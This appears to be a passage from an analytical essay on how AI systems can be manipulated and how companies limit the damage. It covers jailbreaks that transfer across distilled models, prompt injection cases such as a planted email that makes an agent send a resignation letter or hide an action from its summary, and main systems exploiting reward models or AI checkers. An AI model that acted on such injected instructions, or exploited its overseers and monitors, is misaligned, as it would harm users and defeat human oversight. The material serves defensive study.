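Using different models is a better defence, but how much it helps depends on how different they really are. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a small number of models underlie applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields, and even models that companies develop separately seem to process information in similar ways.

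*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes on multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, which had more answer options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the two models have no publicly known connection.

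Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. Not all of this agreement is a fault, because some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, and some wrong answers to exam questions tempt people too. These were ordinary errors, with no attacker involved.

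In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) asked how many different attacks an attacker would need before every model in a group had fallen to at least one. If one attack is enough, the group is no safer than a set of identical copies, whereas needing a separate attack for each model would mean that the models share no weaknesses.

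They started with harmful requests that models are supposed to refuse and searched for strings of text that would make as many models as possible comply. After finding one, they searched for another to use on the models that still refused, and so on. Developers often train models on the answers of a stronger one, a practice called distillation. They trained the models this way on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then on answers from Claude Opus 4.6, and repeated the attack after each stage.

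| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1's answers | After Claude Opus 4.6's answers as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, five of them from the Qwen family | 3.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 |

In a group of ten small models trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, individual robustness fell by 5.3%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15.0%. Testing the models one at a time would have missed much of this change.

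These attacks used full access to the models, and they were jailbreaks rather than deceptive photographs. The attack counts are upper limits, because a better search might find that fewer attacks are enough. Still, it took nearly four attacks to jailbreak eight models from five developers, even after the models were trained on the same two teachers. Variety among models gives real protection, but less than the number of companies suggests, and distillation is reducing that protection.

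### Fewer people looking

Programmers' use of AI agents provides good evidence of how people's attention fades. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 62% of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about a whole class of commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. According to an article by the software vendor Hyrax, users approved 97% of the requests they did see. They were much more careful with plans, which the agent presents before it starts work, and rejected 39% of them.

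Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not alert them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 study of flying with an automated aid, in which people followed recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less. It also cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when an AI showed them a wrong answer.

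A manipulated input can lead to both kinds of error. A shopper who trusts a shopping assistant may buy the candy watch it recommends, which is an error of commission. If a recruitment system ranks a good applicant 300th because rivals have gamed their CVs, the recruiter never opens the applicant's CV, which is an error of omission. The recruiter still has the authority to overrule the system but sees nothing that would prompt them to do so.

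A fair reply is that human attention was never very good, and AI sometimes does better. Hyrax describes a test in which Anthropic compared people with the automated reviewer that now approves Claude Code's actions. People stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the automated reviewer stopped 937 (89%). People stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, but the automated reviewer did not get worse.

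Other fields have similar examples. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) reports that language models checking researchers' selection of studies for a review flagged human errors that could have caused evidence to be lost. About half of the AAAI committee members and chairs who answered a survey agreed that the AI reviews had found problems human reviewers would have missed, though a wider group of respondents thought the AI made too much of minor issues. A Brazilian court's software caught a hidden command on a page that looked normal to a reader.

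People also do not always defer to machines for long. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool but gradually returned to their earlier practice. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent do more without approval but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. The Decoder's account of the same study describes the increase in interruptions as small.

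The test of dangerous commands measured average performance, but an attacker with private access to the automated reviewer would look for more commands like the 116 it let through. A command that gets past the reviewer once may get past it nearly every time, while a person's lapses are harder to predict. However, the people in the test let through 86% of the commands, so an attacker would hardly need to practise to get past them. For this job, replacing human review with AI seems to make an attack harder.

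How much protection a company loses when fewer people check an AI's work depends on how well they were checking it. The company loses very little by removing a prompt that people approve 97% of the time, but it could lose a lot if it stopped showing people the plans.

### How trust changes an attack

As long as a person makes the final decision, an attacker has to mislead both the person and the model. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) call an attack half successful if it fools only the model. They searched 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that seriously considered how people use AI.

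They argue that losing trust in a system can protect people from clumsy attackers. People trust a system that has been right, but soon stop after a few obvious errors, so an attacker who causes many visible mistakes can no longer influence them. Fan and colleagues simulated a series of decisions in which trust rose and fell this way, and found that attacking more often did not always do more damage. Rare, well-timed attacks worked better. For example, an accountant may not check the 21st invoice if an assistant has been right about the first 20.

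How carefully people check an AI's work also depends on the task. They tend to check carefully when a mistake would be expensive and they have time to think, as with a large loan. They check less when little is at stake or when they have to act at once, as in an emergency room. An attack is therefore more likely to succeed during a busy period. Fan and colleagues base this on earlier studies of how people rely on AI, and they tested their attack only in simulation.

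Their feedback loop also requires users to find out about errors, which they often won't. A shopper who is satisfied with a mediocre watch has no reason to trust the assistant less, and a reader who believes that the moon landing photograph is fake may trust the assistant more. Manipulations that people can't detect are the least likely to damage trust, so the loop doesn't limit how often an attacker can use them.

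### Reliance before robustness

The first four premises describe a weakness that developers could in principle remove before much depended on it, and the fifth is that they won't. The best current defences cover small changes and fail on many inputs, while people are already handing work over to AI.

Organisations sometimes replace human judgement with AI before it can do the job well, even when nobody is attacking it. Verma's study had six OpenAI models review 137 papers submitted to a 2017 conference on computational linguistics. Four of the models accepted nearly every paper, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. In Privacy International's tests, recruitment platforms scored generic CVs written by AI higher than CVs written by people, although the AI ones lacked obvious information. An applicant who knows this can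 raise their score by submitting an AI-written CV, without attacking the system.

One counterargument is that people have predicted trouble from adversarial examples for more than a decade, yet there are few known large losses. The plaintiff in Connecticut hid text meant for an AI system, but the court did not have one. Authors have hidden prompts in a few dozen known papers. Two fraudulent websites tried to collect small payments from AI agents. On this view, companies will learn from small losses before they risk large ones. Some already seem to be careful, as they are holding off on using AI for recruitment.

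Some losses may go unnoticed, because a sale won with a perturbation looks like any other sale. But a bank that lost $100 million would investigate, so the lack of known large losses is decent evidence that few have happened so far.

A record without losses is weaker evidence of future safety for copies than for independent people, because copies fail together and small losses may not come before a large one. In the invented example, suppose a fraudster makes one unrehearsed attempt each month. The 1,000 independent reviewers would accept about 50 forgeries every month, and someone would soon raise the alarm. The 1,000 copies would also accept an average of 50 a month, but there would be a 54% chance (0.95¹²) of a whole year without a single loss.

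The incentive to attack will also change. A reader commenting on FAR.AI's 2023 essay on vulnerable machine-learning systems pointed out that people tend to fix a security hole only when somebody would find it worth exploiting. The other holes stay open, and a sudden rise in what depends on AI could make many of them profitable to exploit at the same time. This suggests that a company should not use losses as its signal to stop replacing human judgement with AI, though it does not prove that reliance on AI will grow faster than robustness everywhere.

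### When AI checks AI

As AI produces more work than people can read, other AI systems check some of it. FAR.AI's essay is mainly about this arrangement. It argues that the system doing the work (the "main system") may end up exploiting any model used to train or assess it (a "helper").

A common helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how much people will like an answer. During training, the main system writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training process adjusts the main system's weights to raise the scores. If the reward model overrates answers with many footnotes, even invented ones, training will make the main system invent footnotes more often.

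Projected gradient descent searches for pixels that raise a classifier's loss, and training searches in much the same way for behaviour that raises the reward model's score. If the helper has a weakness, this search may find it, even if nobody plans it and the main system isn't trying to deceive anyone. The essay mentions reward models that gave high scores to gibberish, and a system trained on human feedback that learned to appear to grasp an object without grasping it.

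The authors used their own judgement to rate the risk of different arrangements, based on how strongly the main system is pushed towards exploiting the helper and how able it is to do so.

| What the helper does | Pressure to exploit it | Ability to exploit it | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's answers during training | High | Medium | High |
| Helps people judge work that is too hard for them alone | High | Medium | High |
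| Trains the main system only to imitate people | Low | Medium | Low to medium |
| Tests the main system but does not train it | Medium | Low | Low to medium |

Testing still carries some risk because developers are unlikely to throw away an expensive model that fails. They will probably adjust its training and test it again. After enough rounds, they may have selected a model that passes the test but still has the flaw the test was meant to find.

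The essay then considers what would happen if researchers solved adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, after it does, or never. If they solve it before, people will still read most of what AI systems produce while those systems are vulnerable, so they can catch many exploits themselves, although they could miss a rare or subtle one.

If this weakness is solved only after the first transformative systems are trained, developers will have to train those systems with AI helpers that the systems can exploit. Keeping outsiders away from a system in training is hard but possible, for instance by disconnecting it from the internet, but developers can't cut the system off from the helpers that have to judge it.

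If nobody ever solves the problem, even a well-intentioned system could be tricked into acting against people's interests. The authors imagine countries deterring attacks on their AI by threatening to retaliate, but think this would be unstable because it is often hard to tell who carried out a cyberattack. They also consider agreements between AI systems not to exploit each other.

One reader disagreed with the central example in a long exchange below the essay. In the reader's view, a reward model only has to be right about the kinds of answer the main system currently gives. If people keep rating fresh answers, they will see any exploit and mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. With a fragile reward model, the developer would then need more human ratings, but the main system wouldn't become dangerous. Developers also usually penalise the main system for moving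 too far from its starting point, which limits how much it can exploit the reward model. The reader also mentioned direct preference optimisation, which trains the main system on human preferences without a separate reward model.

One of the essay's authors partly agreed, but thought that the number of ratings needed could become impractical, and compared the process to adversarial training, which still leaves models open to new attacks. The author also worried that if training rewards bad behaviour for a while, later corrections might teach the system to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. The author suspected that direct preference optimisation leaves the same problem in a less visible form.

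Their disagreement depends largely on whether people can recognise an exploit when they see one. The reader explicitly assumed that they can. This assumption is reasonable for gibberish, but it fails when people can't detect the manipulation, and developers most want helpers for work that people can't judge well on their own.

The reader also saw an advantage in fragile AI, because people might be able to trick a secretly misbehaving system into revealing what it had done. The author replied that this might not work for long, since an advanced system could learn to make itself robust.

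Later research on AI overseers is mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements in which language models checked whether a piece of work complied with requirements. A long, impressive account of how the work was done made some of the models confidently reject correct work. It did not make the models miss more errors, although many people had feared it would make them gullible. This is reassuring about one kind of gullibility, but the overseers could always see the evidence of any error, and an attacker would try to hide it.

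Kim and colleagues found a weakness more relevant to FAR.AI's argument. When they used one language model to mark another's answers, the marking model overestimated the accuracy of models worse than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The overestimate was often especially large for models from the same company. The marking model also underestimated models better than itself, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it would have got wrong.

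A developer who adds a second AI to check the first may get much less protection than it expects. If a checker misses 5% of attacks and a second, independent checker also misses 5%, 0.25% of attacks get past both. If the second checker is a copy of the first, 5% still get past both. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns about software companies that use one family of models to write code, defend it and test it. An input that gets past one of these models is likely to get past the others, and there is no different kind of reviewer to catch it.

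## Limiting the damage when a model can still be fooled

A company that can't make its model robust can still control what reaches the model, who else checks the material and what the model may do without permission. These measures work against different kinds of manipulation, and each misses some.

### Giving the model what people see

White letters on a white page mislead a model only because its software extracts text that people can't see. The company can instead open the page in a browser and give the model only a screenshot, or the text that character-recognition software finds in the screenshot. This removes zero-width characters, text off the edge of the page and text in exactly the background colour. An attacker may respond with letters one shade away from white, which software can still detect but people can't see.

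Adrian Saxton, who runs a group of AI agents at home, tested hidden text in September 2026 by publishing a fake council page about bin collections with six instructions for AI readers (Saxton, 2026, *Hidden prompts in web content*). The page showed people a subscription price of £52, but one instruction was to say it was free. Text-extraction software dropped the instructions in a code comment and an image description, but passed on the other four. Rendering the page would have removed three of those four, leaving only a visible note addressed to AI assistants. Saxton's agents reported all four as untrusted and obeyed none, though this was one person's test of one page.

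A company can also extract the text both ways and look for differences, which may be how a Brazilian court's software caught a hidden command. This should work best on court filings and manuscripts, where hidden text rarely has a legitimate purpose. Many web pages hide text for good reasons, such as menus that open on a click and descriptions for blind users, so a comparison would raise many false alarms. Comparing the text also does not detect a reworded abstract or an altered photograph.

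### Cleaning pictures

Re-encoding a picture is meant to remove changes too small to perceive. JPEG compression, for example, divides a picture into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of smooth and finely detailed patterns, and rounds the fine detail most heavily. This rounding may erase a faint perturbation made of fine detail.

The cleaning methods that Jia and colleagues tried lowered their attack's success rate on commercial models, but even with the best method, the attack succeeded more than half the time. An attacker who expects compression can do better by compressing the picture at every step of the search and keeping only the changes that survive. Vassilev and colleagues report that one group defeated 13 published defences by adapting its attacks to each. Vassilev and colleagues also name three approaches that have held up (adversarial training, randomised smoothing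 and formal proofs), and cleaning is not among them. Cleaning can still be worth doing because it takes little computation and may stop someone who reuses an old altered picture.

### Detecting manipulated input

A detector leaves the input alone and tries to flag it as manipulated. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors of adversarial examples, and Vassilev and colleagues cite a proof by Florian Tramèr that detecting such examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. The idea of the proof is as follows:

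1. Suppose a detector accepts every ordinary picture and rejects every picture that someone has altered by up to 8 steps to make the model err.
2. Take a picture that an attacker has altered by up to 4 steps. Search all the pictures within 4 steps of it for one that the detector accepts, and use the model's label for that one.
3. The search always finds something, because the unaltered original is within 4 steps.
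4. Whatever it finds is within 8 steps of the original, so the detector would have rejected it if the model's label were wrong.

A perfect detector for 8 steps would therefore provide a robust classifier for 4 steps, which nobody knows how to build for ordinary photographs. The search would take far too much computation to run, and the proof doesn't rule out useful but imperfect detectors. It is still a reason to be as suspicious of a claim to have solved detection as of a claim to have solved robustness.

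A detector can also send doubtful cases to people. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial system that recognises fraudulent web pages from their appearance and passes uncertain ones to security analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain pages, researchers found 100 that attackers had disguised, mostly by cropping, masking or blurring images. This works when an attack leaves the model unsure, but it would miss an image that makes the model confident of the wrong answer.

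Prompt injection detectors have trouble with text that looks ordinary. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack email about a company restructuring. The email made sending an employee's name and address to an outside site look like a routine compliance step, and it worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch such emails, because a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context.

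### How far developers expect to solve prompt injection

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) concluded that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Test results improved greatly during 2026. In February, VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.6. A single attempt on an agent that operates a computer screen had a 17.8% chance of success. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

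The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on the later Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios when two safeguards were on. One scans incoming material for hidden instructions, and the other blocks dangerous actions. Without them, the attack success rate was 3.7%. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, no successes in 129 would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. Real attackers will also look for kinds of attack that the scenarios didn't include.

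Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that in October OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a score of 97.13% for resisting instructions in outside material. If each attack had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker who made 24 attempts would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. The companies use different tests, so these figures can't be used to rank their models.

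Nobody quoted in these accounts promises complete protection. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported in June that Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem". In December Mick McNeil, who heads the agent-platform company Deliverance AI, said that no vendor could honestly promise to catch every injection (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). A company can reasonably expect prompt injection to become rare, but it should plan for some attacks to succeed.

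### Second opinions

Most pairs of AI checkers are neither fully independent nor identical. Suppose that two models check documents and that each misses 5% of forgeries. If ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for independent checkers to 1 for copies, the share that gets past both is

0.05² + ρ × 0.05 × 0.95.

| Correlation | Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Share of forgeries that gets past both | Average number of forgeries needed to get one past both |
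|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 400 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 0.73% | 138 |
| 0.5 | 52.5% | 2.63% | 38 |
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 20 |

A correlation of 0.1 between the two checkers' mistakes nearly triples the number of forgeries that get through. Their mistakes may be more correlated under attack than they ordinarily are, because an attacker who builds a perturbation on several models at once is searching for weaknesses they share. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker independently rejects 2% of honest documents and a document must pass both, almost 4% of honest documents fail.

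*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. Some of the strategies worked on 21 of the 41 tasks and on models from several developers. But the organisers also published 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen and failed on every closed model. The organisers selected these attacks because they didn't transfer, so their number doesn't measure how common such attacks are, but they do show that one model sometimes resists an attack that fooled another.

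Giving a model several kinds of input may protect it less than one would expect. Vassilev and colleagues warn that changing only the picture or only the text can mislead a model that combines the two, and that researchers have found efficient ways to attack both together. A company would do better to have separate systems judge the picture and the text, and to compare their answers. Even then, a seller who supplies both the photograph and the description can tamper with both.

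Checking against a source that the attacker doesn't control gives better protection, and it can also expose lies that look ordinary. For example, a shopping assistant could look up a watch's model number in the manufacturer's catalogue. No model fell for the fake DeBank site once Zscaler had supplied the real one. But the assistant must not use the suspect material for the lookup, because a reverse image search with an altered photograph, for instance, can return results about the wrong person.

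### Limiting what the model can do

Limits on an agent's powers can help against every kind of manipulation, because they don't depend on anyone noticing it. Vassilev and colleagues advise designers to consider building systems on the assumption that prompt injection is possible, for example by giving several models different permissions. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to deceive the worker, so it caps the refunds with ordinary software.

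OpenAI's engineers look for a route from a "source", through which an outsider can influence the agent, to a "sink", an action that could do harm. For example, an agent might read a web page (a source) and then send an email (a sink). Saxton's system cuts this route by allowing only an agent with read-only tools to read web pages. If any other agent does read one, a separate program stops it from writing files, sending messages or running commands for the rest of that run. The program applies a fixed rule without using a language model, so no wording on the page can create an exception. None of Saxton's agents tried to obey the page about bins, so that test never triggered the rule. He tests it separately by replaying actions that it should block.

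Microsoft has developed a more general system called FIDES, which controls how information flows through an agent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. In such systems, software tracks which data came from untrusted sources and refuses certain actions that depend on that data. Willison (2026) relays simpler advice for unattended coding agents, which is to run them in an isolated environment, restrict their network access and keep passwords and keys out of their reach.

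Separating reading from acting has two weaknesses. If the reading agent passes free text to an agent with more powers, the text can carry an injected instruction. Passing only a price or a date in a fixed format prevents that, although the price may still be false. The separation also doesn't help when the model's job is to give a judgement. For example, a manipulated AI peer reviewer can recommend a bad paper even if it has no access to email or files.

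### When human approval helps

OpenAI's account of Atlas describes a test in which an automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email or completing a purchase. The user would almost certainly have stopped the resignation if the confirmation request had shown the recipient and the full letter, but might have approved it if the request had said only "Send your reply?"

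Approval therefore works best when ordinary software builds the request from the action itself rather than from the model's description of it. For example, when a ChatGPT safeguard called Safe Url detects that the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to an outside party, it blocks the transfer or shows the user exactly what would be sent. But someone who approves a payment also needs a way to check the details. If the bank account number came from a fraudulent invoice, displaying it accurately helps only when the approver compares it with the number already on file.

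Human approval is not an effective safeguard when the approver sees only a harmless account of what the agent is doing. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers usually had to make an agent take a harmful action and also keep any sign of it out of its final answer. In one task, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user saw nothing unusual. Attempts succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Real attacks like these probably succeed less often, because the contestants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to trigger. Many agents keep a log of their actions, but Dziemian and colleagues consider these logs too long and complicated for people to inspect effectively.

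An approver who looks at an altered photograph also sees nothing wrong with it, but can still catch the model's error by deciding what the photograph shows before learning the model's answer. Knowing the subject helps, since research that Fan and colleagues cite found that people who are confident in their own judgement defer less to AI, even when the AI is very certain. Approvers should also receive few requests, to avoid the approval fatigue that Anthropic saw among users of Claude Code.

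### Records and penalties

Companies can limit undetected damage by keeping records and checking a sample of decisions later. The record should include the exact file the model received, because a printout leaves out any hidden text. It should also include the model's version, its answer and what the approver saw.

An auditor can find the effects of a manipulation without spotting the manipulation itself. A person judges an adversarial example correctly, by definition, so the auditor can judge a random sample without seeing the model's answers, then compare the two. If attackers have manipulated 1% of decisions, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. People and models also disagree about honest material, so the auditor should look for patterns, such as many disagreements about one seller. But the same sample would have only a 0.3% chance of including a single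 forged document among 100,000, and an audit can't reverse a payment already made.

Records also make it easier to punish attackers. SC Media's *Man banned from electronic filing after hiding AI prompt injection* (2026) reports that the judge in the Connecticut case called the hidden text "serious litigation abuse". Penalties like this should deter litigants, authors and established sellers, who have to give their names and have something to lose. To deter an attacker who only weighs gains against losses, the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught must exceed the expected gain. If cheating is worth $10,000 and the penalty is $100,000, the chance of getting caught must be above 10%. It may be well below that for an attacker who uses a faint perturbation, and the owner of an anonymous website may feel safe whatever the penalty.

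Fraud against face recognition gives some idea of the limits of deterrence. Although fraud was already a crime, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, some of them with masks or faked videos, according to Vassilev and colleagues. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me in a $2.5 million benefits fraud.

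### What the EU and NIST ask for

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The general duty to resist outsiders seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, which the article doesn't name. The article also allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup systems and fail-safe plans.

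These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, citing delays in preparing technical standards. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU officially publishes these standards, regulators will presume that companies following them meet the corresponding duties.

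Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A recruitment tool launched in early 2027 could therefore stay outside Article 15 for years. Ordinary shopping assistants aren't on the Act's high-risk list.

The University of Edinburgh's *Why AI is still a fragile and vulnerable technology* argues that the Act sets "an impossibly high bar" if "resilient" has its ordinary meaning. That would be true if the law required a model that nobody can fool. But the words "appropriate" and "where appropriate" allow a more modest reading, in which a company may use an imperfect model if it also limits the harm from mistakes. These words don't make clear how much protection is enough. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues,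 identifies shortcomings in these provisions and aims to help the people writing the standards.

The voluntary 2025 guide by Vassilev and colleagues for NIST, the US standards agency, classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life at which the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. These goals include making a system unavailable, corrupting its answers, extracting private information and getting around restrictions on its use. A company can use the categories to check whether it has overlooked a kind of attack, but the guide deliberately does not recommend how much risk to accept.
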